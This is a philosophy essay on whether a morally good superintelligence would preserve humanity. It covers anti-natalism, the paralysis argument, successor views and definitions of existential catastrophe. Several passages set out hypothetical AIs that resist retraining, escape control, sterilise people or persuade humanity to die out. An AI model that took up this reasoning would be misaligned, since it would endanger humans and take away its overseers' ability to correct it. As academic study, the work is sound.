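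I think the more useful objection here is to step 4, which depends on what life is like. A superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and prevent most violence. If it cut the bad in a typical life from 40 units to 10, the bad would weigh 50 even weighted five to one against the good, and having children would be permissible again. So a machine that accepted every other step could respond by making children's lives better, which would violate nobody's rights.

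### The paralysis argument

In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) start from the same preference for avoiding harm and reach an even stranger conclusion, that we should do as little as possible. They don't believe this conclusion, but they think deontologists can avoid it only by changing their theories or accepting a very demanding morality.

Their example is a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of them fertilises the egg. So the drive can easily cause one person to be born instead of another, and that person's life will affect who is born later. Some of these people will drive. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents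 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. The drive to the supermarket will therefore lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and it will prevent others.

A utilitarian can let the deaths an action causes and the deaths it prevents cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a deontologist can't. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice that save someone's life if you roll below the average and kill someone otherwise. You get a dollar either way. Deontologists should refuse to roll, because a chance of saving a life doesn't make up for a chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice again and again, with groceries in place of the dollar. If you sit still at home, people will die in accidents anyway, but you will only have allowed their deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen mention a precedent in the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*,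 in which a person sits motionless until he starves and so harms no living thing.

One natural reply is that these deaths don't matter morally because nobody can foresee them, and James Lenman defends a view like this. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say how unlikely a death must be before we may ignore it. Suppose you are about to press a button for some modest benefit, believing that it has a negligible chance of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million, you ought to reconsider.

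Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, gives a better reply. She holds that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm by it is no stronger than the reason against allowing harm. The surgeon greatly raises his patient's risk of death. The distant effects of a trip to the supermarket are as likely to save any given person as to kill her, so they don't make driving there worse than staying at home. This view fits the cases that make deontology attractive and still permits everyday acts.

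MacAskill and Mogensen reject replies of this kind by describing a town that considers buying a self-driving ambulance, which will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. This is a real difficulty for Unruh, though she could perhaps reply that the ambulance will kill a particular person as a result of a policy the town chose, whereas the driver has no policy of causing accidents. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument is correct, and it seems to me more credible than the conclusion that we should all sit still. Her answer helps less with having children, because parents know that their own child will suffer. Whether they raise that child's risk depends on whether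 one can compare existing with never existing.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If the distant effects of our actions matter most, they argue, we may act as long as we devote our lives to improving the distant future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. A machine that followed this advice would try to keep us alive. But the advice depends on a long future being a great benefit. Preventing extinction leads to an enormous number of births, and someone who accepted the five-step argument would see each one as a wrong.

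### May an AI stop people from having children?

Suppose that, despite these replies, creating people is wrong and a superintelligence knows it. It could obey this duty by not creating anyone. It could follow the paralysis argument by doing nothing, which would be harmless. Anyone who thinks the machine would threaten humanity still has to explain why it would interfere with us.

It would be odd to kill people to stop them from acting wrongly. Most deontologists hold that duties give agent-relative reasons, which apply to a particular agent because of who that agent is, as a parent has a reason to favour her own child. My duty not to kill doesn't require me to minimise the number of killings, so I may not kill one person even to prevent two murderers from killing five. In the same way, a duty not to create people would not entitle a machine to kill those who do. In this respect deontology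 is safer than negative utilitarianism. D'Alessandro accepts that an AI with purely agent-relative duties presumably wouldn't wipe us out to prevent us from having children.

He thinks the machine might kill or disable humans to keep *itself* from committing more wrongs later. Suppose people plan to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. It would then help create perhaps 10²³ beings, and it would regard creating each one as a wrong. If its duty is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it should kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ humans alive now. Some philosophers, including Heuer, Otsuka and Côté, defend the principle that one should violate a few rights when this is necessary to avoid violating more oneself later.

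This principle is controversial. Imagine a man who has hidden a bomb that will kill five people. He repents, but can stop the explosion only by throwing a passer-by onto the bomb. If he does, he will have killed one person instead of five. Many people would say he still must not do it, because the passer-by's right to life is no weaker than it would be if someone else had hidden the bomb. But it is uncomfortable to say that he must let himself become a mass murderer. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh discusses Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna's challenge to deontologists to account for cases of letting oneself do harm. She argues that climate change has a similar structure, so deontologists can't dismiss such cases as mere puzzles.

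Even if the man may throw the passer-by, the machine's position is different because it can refuse to help. D'Alessandro's scenario requires a machine strong enough to kill or disable everyone but too weak to refuse a request. An AI might be like this for a time, able to release a virus but unable to stop engineers from retraining it. A superintelligence that had escaped human control could refuse. The principle also permits violating rights only when necessary, so the machine would have to try sabotage, bargaining and plain refusal before it considered killing.

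D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace an AI that kept refusing. Hendrycks gives a related reason to expect this, that AIs with weaker constraints tend to outcompete stricter ones because they have more options. If the replacement were a modified version of the same AI, the original might regard the replacement's acts as its own. D'Alessandro compares the original to someone who learns that brain surgery will turn her into a murderous sadist. She would feel responsible for preventing the crimes of the person who woke up.

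She probably would, and if a surgeon tried to operate on her by force, she might be entitled to fight him off, perhaps even to kill him. But she would not be entitled to kill everyone else in the hospital. Most human beings, and certainly all babies, have no part in any plan to retrain an AI, so self-defence gives the AI no right to kill them. The same reply works against D'Alessandro's suggestion that an AI could appeal to Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, which allows us to break ordinary rules when keeping them would make us tools of evil. Her reading lets you lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, but it would take much more to justify killing the neighbours.

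W. D. Ross's theory leaves a little more room for disaster. Ross held that we have several duties, which we must weigh against each other when they conflict. D'Alessandro points out that the duty not to create people who will suffer could then outweigh the duty not to harm people who already exist. This is consistent with what Ross said, but it requires a further claim about how much weight each duty has. I find it hard to believe that a possible person's complaint about being born could be nearly as strong as a living person's complaint about being killed. But the complaints of many possible people might together be strong enough, and a theory that allows this doesn't guarantee that humans would survive.

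Another question is what a machine may do to prevent other people's wrongs when it can do so without committing any of its own. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom D'Alessandro quotes, thinks it would be strange to believe that I mustn't kill innocent people but deny that it is better if fewer people kill them. If he is right, a machine that thought procreation was wrong would have some reason to reduce it. D'Alessandro suggests that painless mass sterilisation might count as permissible, depending on the AI's scruples. I doubt that any plausible theory of rights would permit it. A man who secretly sterilised his neighbour because he disapproved of her plan to have children would do her a terrible wrong, even if his views about children were correct.

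### Persuading humanity to die out

Persuasion is harder to rule out, because hardly any moral theory forbids telling people the truth. Contractualists, who hold that moral principles must be justifiable to each person they affect, seem to have especially weak grounds to object. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People alive today could surely reject a principle that let a machine kill or sterilise them. But if they all chose not to have children, it is unclear who could complain, since people who are never born can't reject anything. D'Alessandro reports that Finneron-Burns, who examined human extinction from Scanlon's viewpoint in 2017, found no obvious moral objection to voluntary extinction.

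Some philosophers go further and use consent to argue that having children is wrong. D'Alessandro traces this argument to Seana Shiffrin, among others. It holds that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent, and nobody consents to being born. Remaining childless imposes nothing on anyone. One reply is that we need a person's consent when we can ask for it. When we can't, as with an unconscious patient, we usually go by what she would probably accept, and most people seem glad to be alive. But the comparison isn't perfect, because the patient already exists and needs treatment.

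D'Alessandro also worries that an AI certain of anti-natalism might dismiss every human objection as unreasonable. This danger would come from an AI misunderstanding Scanlon's contractualism, not from the theory itself. If wrongness depends on what people can reasonably reject, the AI can't first decide that procreation is wrong and then use that verdict to dismiss people's objections.

D'Alessandro thinks a machine might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who would persuade or coerce everyone else. But if the leaders used coercion, the rights of the people they coerced would again be an objection. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. The dealer isn't excused just because somebody else does the shooting. A machine that persuaded a government to make sterilisation compulsory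 would have no better excuse than the dealer.

So the AI would have to persuade people one by one, and whether they had really consented would depend on how it persuaded them. Philosophers often define manipulation as influencing someone by deception or pressure. D'Alessandro observes that a superhumanly persuasive AI might not need deception, and that it is unclear how much pressure is too much. He compares the result to a suicide influenced by mental illness or social pressure, which can be a tragedy even if the person in some sense chose it.

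One test of consent is whether the machine could have persuaded the same people to want many children instead. If it could have, their agreement reflects its skill more than the quality of its reasons, and it would be strange to call that consent. The test offers less reassurance if anti-natalism is true, because the machine could then present sound arguments and answer questions honestly. People who understood the arguments and agreed would have consented about as fully as anyone ever does to anything, and the machine would still have brought about the end of humanity.

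Honest persuasion would end humanity only if nearly everyone agreed. If the machine convinced 99.99% of people, 800,000 would remain, and they could repopulate the Earth. They would presumably include the people least open to argument, and their children might inherit some of that resistance. A machine that respected rights would have to keep trying to persuade each new generation.

### Refusing to count

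Weighing billions against 10²³ assumes that the numbers matter. In 1977, John Taurek denied that they do, at least in the usual way. If a thousand people each have a headache, nobody has a headache a thousand times as bad. Taurek thought that a million deaths are likewise no greater a harm than one, because each person loses only her own life.

His followers need to say what we should do when we can save either a small group or a large one. Some would toss a coin, some would save whichever group they preferred, and some would hold a lottery that gave each group a chance in proportion to its size. Others try to show that we should save the larger group anyway. D'Alessandro considers the lotteries plainly unsafe. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, he writes, the weighted lottery would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

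I don't think his example works. A lottery is a way of being fair to people who can't all have what they need, but in this example nobody's interests conflict. The people who would die in the smaller disaster would die in the larger one too. So choosing the smaller disaster saves 4 billion people and leaves no one worse off, and Taurek can recommend it without adding anything up.

The odds would be right if an AI could save either 8 billion humans or 4 billion other beings, such as digital minds. If there were 72 billion digital minds, we would have only one chance in ten. But an AI that counted each human and digital mind equally and saved the larger group would give us no chance.

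Taurek's argument is also about whom to save, and doesn't imply that anyone may kill. Combined with a duty not to kill, it might protect us better than the harm-benefit asymmetry does. If a duty gives way when a million lives are at stake, a superintelligence could face stakes that high, but if lives don't add up, no number of them can outweigh the duty. D'Alessandro is right that refusing to add up lives is not enough by itself, because an agent that refuses could still value some quite different kind of good more than any human life.

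### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists judge an act by asking whether a person of good character would do it. This was the most popular approach among philosophers in general in the same 2020 survey. It is hard to imagine a kind, just and humble person exterminating humanity, but easier to imagine one so moved by suffering that she gently advises people not to have children, as Metzinger's machine might. Virtue ethicists could disagree about whether her compassion was excessive, and the theory has no formula for settling the question. It is also unclear which traits would be virtues in a machine, since courage, loyalty and temperance are good traits for creatures that can die, have friends and get hungry. D'Alessandro sets virtue ethics aside because no widely accepted version makes straightforward predictions about such cases.

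## Is there a moral reason for humans, rather than a better successor, to exist?

Suppose a superintelligence harms no one, but builds machines that are wiser, kinder and happier than people. Over a century or two, people come to admire these machines so much that they stop having children. The last human dies comfortably in old age, and the machines carry on. Nobody has been killed, sterilised or deceived, so we can't object that people's rights were violated. If something has still gone wrong, it must be because humans in particular ought to exist, even when beings as good or better would replace them.

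The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of dying out from the permanent absence of humans that follows it, and uses this distinction to sort views about extinction into three groups:

- On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only in so far as the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early.
- On **further-loss views**, extinction is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards.
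- On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without humans would be better than one with them, though most ways of getting there would be terrible.

| View | An AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | People freely choose to die out, and nothing replaces them | People freely choose to die out, and successors follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad | Not bad |
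| Further-loss | Very bad, perhaps mainly because of the lost future | Very bad | Depends on whether the successors supply what the world would lose |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but its result is an improvement | Good | Depends on why the world is better without humans |

Torres, who broadly accepts an equivalence view, thinks billions of violent deaths would be bad enough without adding anything about the future. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the further-loss view. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime if everyone refused to have children. A pro-extinctionist who objects to the damage humans do to forests and oceans might object just as much to machines that covered the Earth in solar panels.

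Successors matter most to people who hold further-loss views. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a stable population and hundred-year lives. The same number of equally happy machines should satisfy someone who regrets the loss of that much happiness, but may not satisfy someone who regrets the end of human jokes and family dinners.

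Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of ours, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. Machines that replaced us could be "human" by this definition, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct. But people who fear that AI will end humanity usually mean that there will be no more people like us, so the survival premise has to use "human" in the ordinary sense.

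### How bad do people think extinction is?

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the second destroys the whole human future.

In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published studies with a total of 2,507 participants that tested this. In one study, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Only 23% judged the step from 80% to everyone to be worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers drew attention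 to the long-term consequences. When participants learnt that survivors would go on to build a utopia, about three-quarters considered extinction uniquely bad.

Most people start with a view close to equivalence, apparently because they are thinking about the victims. They notice the lost future when nobody dies, or when somebody points it out. This only weakly supports the claim that *humans* must continue. The utopia had the largest effect, which suggests that people care a great deal about how good the future is, and successors might provide a good future too.

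Later research in the United States and China by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and others found that people want society to do much more to prevent extinction but don't think this should be its top priority. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the top priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change these opinions.

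### Would successors do just as well?

Everyone alive today will die, many of them horribly, whether or not humanity continues. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that extinction is different because no one is left after those deaths. Some philosophers say this matters because of all the happy lives that would never begin. Others say it matters because humanity itself is worth conserving.

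Johann Frick defends the second answer. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. Someone who values Welsh wants there to be Welsh speakers in a hundred years, but needn't want as many of them as possible. Similarly, one can have a reason to make sure there are future people without having a reason to fill the universe with happy ones. Frick's view therefore suits someone who sees no reason to create hedonium but still thinks human extinction would be bad.

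Whether machines could sustain humanity depends on what humanity is, which Frick leaves open. The essay *‘Humanity’* observes that people often talk as if humanity were a corporate entity, independent of its individual members. A company can survive the departure of its entire staff. If humanity is valuable because it can reason, love and choose between right and wrong, machines that can do these things might carry it on. They can't if its value depends on human biology, but then we need to know why biology should matter so much.

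G. A. Cohen defended a form of conservatism on which we have reason to keep particular valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something slightly better. Someone who owns a fine old painting can reasonably refuse to swap it for one he agrees is better, because he values that particular painting. On this view, we have a reason not to replace humanity, however much better its successors would be.

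But an improvement could outweigh this reason. In *A good exit*, Handfield points out that Cohen himself thought it could be overridden, and Handfield expects other considerations to outweigh it eventually. The man with the painting might give it up to save a hospital. Conservatism would also give a reason to preserve the successors once they existed, so it can't justify getting rid of them later to make room for more people.

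Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our activities matter to us partly because we expect other people to go on living and valuing similar things. He imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your natural death. You would live just as long, but you might well see less point in looking for a cure for cancer, writing a novel or restoring an old building. James Lenman makes a similar point by comparing the last generation to a couple who planned to have children and find they can't.

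Handfield puts this into a simple formula. The well-being of generation *i*, when there will be *n* generations in total, is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the shared goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose our private goods are worth 70 and our shared goods would be worth 30 if humanity continued for a long time. If we are the last generation, we lose most of the 30 even if nobody harms us. The shared part can also be negative. If our descendants will be tyrants who burn our books, we may be better off without them.

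The formula doesn't require later generations to be human. Handfield says in a footnote that it depends on cultural continuity, not biology. If aliens in a distant galaxy happened to write the symphonies we had hoped for from our descendants, that would do nothing for us. Machines that had learnt from us and cared about finishing our work would be different. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such machines could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after ours. So Scheffler's argument counts strongly against replacing us with indifferent machines, but much less against replacing us with machines that love Bach and want to cure cancer. It may still give some reason against the second kind of replacement, since many people's projects include their own grandchildren or the future of a village,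 church or nation, and a machine can't simply take a grandchild's place.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks Scheffler puts too much weight on preserving what we already value. If only preservation mattered, culture might as well never change. Knutzen develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction would be a shame because humanity has started things it hasn't finished. Knutzen's main example is science, because each generation can bring us closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature. He contrasts it with art, which we may want to continue but can't complete. He compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they never see the finish.

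Knutzen thinks that scientific progress matters for more than making people better off. He compares two possible futures with the same average well-being. In one, humanity lasts longer, so total well-being is higher, but its culture stagnates. In the other, humanity has a shorter future but reaches its full cultural potential. Knutzen finds the shorter future more meaningful, and thinks this gives us some reason to prefer it. Critics may doubt that a history can be meaningful in the way a life can. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if lives and histories are alike in this way, our reasons to prevent extinction will be quite different from those Knutzen describes.

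Even if Knutzen is right, his argument is a poor defence against replacement. He says the value of finishing science is impersonal, meaning that it doesn't depend on which people do the work. He is thinking of different human beings, and someone could insist that the work must be done by humans. But if what matters is that somebody continues the work we began until nature is understood, a superintelligence would probably finish it much sooner. The argument also stops applying once the work is done, so if a machine completed physics next year, there would be one less reason for humans to continue existing, as Knutzen accepts.

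### The case for making way

People who welcome successors tend to think of them as descendants rather than invaders. The roboticist Hans Moravec called advanced robots our "mind children". He thought they would carry forward what we had learnt, much as biological children do, and that we should give them every advantage and retire when we could no longer contribute. On this view, a future full of robots would not be a defeat for humanity.

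Richard Sutton, who did much to create reinforcement learning, puts more weight on the claim that succession is inevitable. He argues that nobody controls AI research worldwide, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and build minds that surpass ours, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them, and should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

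The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep growing and discovering new kinds of value. Faggella opposes a careless race to build advanced AI because it might produce a powerful machine that isn't conscious.

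The most carefully argued case comes from Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It runs roughly like this:

1. If we can make the lives of future generations much better at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. The land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if we used them for these beings.
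4. We could make way for them without much cost to ourselves.
5. So we should engineer our own extinction and let them replace us.

Shiller supports step 1 by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that we mustn't choose a much worse future for a small benefit. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for a small economic gain, even though the people who suffered wouldn't have existed otherwise. If we accept that principle, he argues, it is hard to see why we may refuse a much better future to avoid a small loss. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can't easily reject this argument, because the choice here is about *which* beings to create. She may think there is no reason to have a child, yet agree that a couple who are going to have one should prefer a healthy child.

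He doesn't want anyone to kill, commit suicide or suffer. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have the machines for company. He grants that people may have a right to have children, and he leaves open whether humans have a duty to let themselves be replaced, claiming only that doing so would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

Shiller answers three objections. Some people say that hardship gives life depth. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give machines whatever limitations were good for them. Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. He expects it to be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution did not build for repair, and he adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third objection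 is that humans might add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that we could in any case keep a few small human communities.

Step 4 is weaker than Shiller allows. If Scheffler is right, people's lives lose much of their point when they expect humanity to end soon, and that is a serious harm. Shiller would say that we should set aside our attachment to our own species because it is a bias like racism or sexism. But most people don't think a mother is objectionably biased if she loves her own son more than a cleverer boy next door, or that she should exchange one for the other. To accept Shiller's reply, we would need an argument that attachment to humanity is more like racism than like a mother's love.

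The comparison with parents also raises a problem for Moravec and Sutton. A daughter can usually succeed without displacing her brothers and sisters. If we owe our mind children something because they are our children, we presumably owe our human children at least as much. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't support Sutton's case for welcoming it, since death is also inevitable and we still have reason to put it off.

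A more worrying possibility is that the successors would feel nothing. They might write love poems and describe their joy without experiencing anything. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious one, but he warns opponents of replacement not to rely on this doubt, because better theories of the mind might remove it.

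Until they do, the doubt seems a strong reason for delay. Waiting a century would lose one century of a very long future if the machines are conscious, and would prevent an irreversible disaster if they aren't. A superintelligence might be able to settle the matter, but it would need more than moral knowledge, because it could know that conscious beings matter and still be wrong about which machines are conscious.

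### Do these reasons apply to an AI?

Even if some of the arguments for keeping humanity show that people have strong moral reasons not to make way for a better successor, a superintelligence may not have the same reasons.

If a father sees his daughter and another child drowning, he has an agent-relative reason to save his daughter first. A passing stranger doesn't share that reason, though she may recognize that he has it. Many of our reasons to want humanity to continue seem to be agent-relative too. We want our projects to flourish and our families to have descendants because they are *ours*. Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity is also addressed to human beings. A superintelligence could understand all of this, and agree that we are right to care, without sharing that loyalty.

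Handfield thinks the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial, and that they can conflict with impartial ones. Billions of years from now, as the Sun swells and later the stars go out, there will be a generation whose children could only have wretched lives. Having children might still give that generation's projects a little more time, so its members would have a partial reason to continue and an impartial reason to stop. A superintelligence that built very happy successors could create a similar conflict much sooner, between our partial reasons to continue and the impartial good.

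An impartial machine would take some account of our attachments, just as the stranger at the lake should take some account of the father's grief. Handfield notes that any benevolent observer would want our projects to go well. But the machine would weigh our disappointment against everything else, including the happiness of a vast number of successors. It could also reduce that disappointment by making successors who continued our work, or by waiting until people no longer minded.

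Reasons that do apply to everyone often don't favour humans in particular. More happiness and a complete physics are good whoever brings them about, so they give a machine reason to preserve us only if we are the best means to them, and we probably wouldn't be. The arguments that most clearly favour humans may not apply to an AI, and many that do apply are equally compatible with replacing us, which leaves a gap in the case for the survival premise.

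Frick and Cohen come closest to giving such a reason. On Frick's view, if humanity has final value, anyone who can recognise that value has some reason to sustain it. Cohen considered two versions of conservatism, one about things that are ours and one about things that already exist. The second could apply to a machine as much as to us. Handfield remarks that it isn't especially agent-centred, because it requires us to prevent the destruction of valuable things, not just to avoid destroying them ourselves. A superintelligence that accepted either Frick's view or this version of Cohen's would have a reason to preserve humans in particular.

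This reason would protect us reliably only if no amount of happiness elsewhere could outweigh it, and even then humanity might only just survive. A few thousand speakers can sustain a language, and Shiller's small communities might sustain our species. That would satisfy the survival premise, even though almost everyone who might have had descendants would have none.

A machine might also have agent-relative reasons to spare us. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that letting humanity die out, even if everyone agreed to it, would wrong the people who sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. An AI that grew out of human science and writing has benefited from the same sacrifices, so perhaps it owes something to the dead and to the people who made it. But gratitude usually has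 limits. A son who owes everything to his parents should look after them, but few people think he must also make sure they have more children. A machine could also have special ties to other machines that gave it reasons to favor them over us.

If the true morality contains agent-relative reasons, humans and a superintelligence could agree on every moral truth and still have reason to work against each other. Two fathers on a sinking boat with one life jacket may each be right to want it for his own child, and neither would change his mind if he understood ethics better.

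## If a good AI would end humanity, should humans accept it?

Someone who thinks a good superintelligence would be safe can reply to all these cases that if ending humanity is the right thing to do, a machine that will do it is no danger. Müller and Cannon come close to this view. They write that if ending the species were the most ethical course, we should "probably not call this a risk". They think there are some arguments, for example evolutionary ones, that extinction would be ethically best, though they don't spell these out, and they add that it might not involve harming anyone. Dung concludes in a footnote that if humanity's extinction is morally good, "we probably ought not to resist it".

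Müller and Cannon's remark is about the definition of "existential risk". If the term excludes every morally justified extinction, an AI that always does what is right is no existential risk by definition, and the argument no longer needs the survival premise. But the conclusion is then much less informative, because it leaves open whether humanity would survive. Similarly, a patient who asks whether an operation is dangerous wants to know whether he will survive it, and telling him that if he dies, it will be for the best doesn't answer his question. Dung's remark is about what people should do, which a definition can't settle.

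### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The definitions that researchers already use partly resemble Müller and Cannon's. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring an early end to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin most of its prospects. A superintelligence built on Earth would presumably count as such life (if "life" includes machines), so it could kill every human without causing an extinction in Bostrom's sense.

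The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that he uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, so the definition protects human beings less than it seems to. Ord focuses on human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he fears a world in which nothing does. A machine that always did what was right would respond to moral reasons better than we do.

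Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and rejects it. Every species eventually dies out, so only a premature extinction could be a catastrophe. Being replaced by artificial intelligence also need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI were intelligent and sentient. She therefore considers the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but finds that this definition excludes outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

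| Definition of an existential catastrophe | Conscious machines with excellent lives and morals replace us | An unconscious machine kills us and makes only paperclips | A tyranny keeps humans miserable forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No | Yes | No |
| Bostrom's definition | No | Yes | Yes |
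| Ord's definition | No | Yes | Yes |

All humans are dead in the first two outcomes, but only the simplest definition counts both as catastrophes. Greaves adds in a footnote that even an AI that felt nothing could end humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, if it then created large numbers of beings with good lives.

Even with these definitions, the optimistic argument doesn't hold in every case. A machine that ended all life on Earth to prevent suffering, and then switched itself off, would have caused the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. A defender would have to say the extinction wasn't *premature*, because it came when it should have.

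The definitions also don't determine which outcomes we should accept. Under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, it would be an existential catastrophe if wise and happy creatures from another planet replaced us, but not if equally wise and happy machines of our own making did. This is because the creatures would neither come from Earth nor owe their existence to us. It is hard to believe that this difference settles whether we should resist. Convergence Analysis accepts that, on Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all.

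### A safe machine or a moral one

D'Alessandro asks which we should want if an AI can't be both moral and safe. By a safe AI he means one whose behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. He would choose safety when the danger is extinction or something comparable, though he leaves open whether we might build a machine that would kill five people to achieve something extremely important. This is mainly a question about what to build, because once a superintelligence had escaped human control, it might not matter whether we accepted its decisions. He gives four reasons for his choice:

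- We can usually reverse safety measures, but nobody can reverse extinction.
- What is morally best may not be what we ought to do all things considered.
- There may be no moral truths for a machine to follow.
- Loyalty to humanity may itself be a moral reason to protect it.

People who build a safe AI can still make way for something better if they later become convinced that they should, but nobody can put it right if a supposedly moral AI ends humanity by mistake. D'Alessandro thinks this should persuade even people who would in principle accept whatever a moral AI does, because they should be at least slightly unsure that any particular AI is following the correct principles. But this is a reason to wait, and it gets weaker as they become surer. It also assumes that a safe AI would let people change their minds, and a superintelligence that preserved humanity whatever anybody told it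 might be hard to reverse too.

D'Alessandro draws on the philosopher Dale Dorsey for the claim that what morality requires may not settle what we should do. In Dorsey's example, Andrea can go to a distant private college, as she has long planned, or attend the state university near home and support her struggling family. Dorsey thinks that morality requires her to stay, but that all things considered it would be appropriate for her to go. D'Alessandro suggests that humans might likewise have compelling non-moral reasons to prevent a morally right extinction, for example because it would wreck our long-term plans or cut short an incomparably good story. Bostrom's wish to keep one galaxy for humans, even if that meant somewhat less total pleasure, seems to express a similar attitude.

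The comparison with Andrea is not very close. Her family would lose some emotional support, but if morality really demanded the end of humanity, the stakes would presumably be enormous, and the value of a good story seems small by comparison. The wish to stay alive is a better candidate for a reason that could outweigh morality. As Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu allows that someone whom morality requires to die for his country might still have most reason to desert. Other philosophers deny that this is possible because they think moral requirements always outweigh other kinds of reasons. If Dorsey and Savulescu are right, a rational machine might also have non-moral reasons that outweighed its duty to spare us.

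The possibility that there are no moral truths matters only to someone deciding what to build, because asking what to do about a morally required extinction already assumes that some moral truths exist. D'Alessandro argues that if realism is false, moral rules may have no more force than strong social conventions, but we would certainly still have self-interested reasons to protect our future. Someone unsure about realism would therefore be giving up something she certainly cares about for a requirement that may not exist. An anti-realist could doubt that self-interest gives anyone objective reasons either, but she wouldn't need an objective reason to want to go on living.

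### The benevolent aliens

D'Alessandro takes the idea of loyalty from *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams's essay on our concern for our own species. Williams (2006) imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth. If they propose to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. But suppose they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to destruction, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In the hardest case, which D'Alessandro quotes, benevolent and far-sighted aliens understand that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve "until we are removed". The question is then whether we should help them remove us.

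Williams expects a threatened humanity to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would call on people to stand up for human beings. He thinks this would be an ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species, just as members of a threatened people may appeal to loyalty to their culture. He thinks the only question left to ask at such a moment would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

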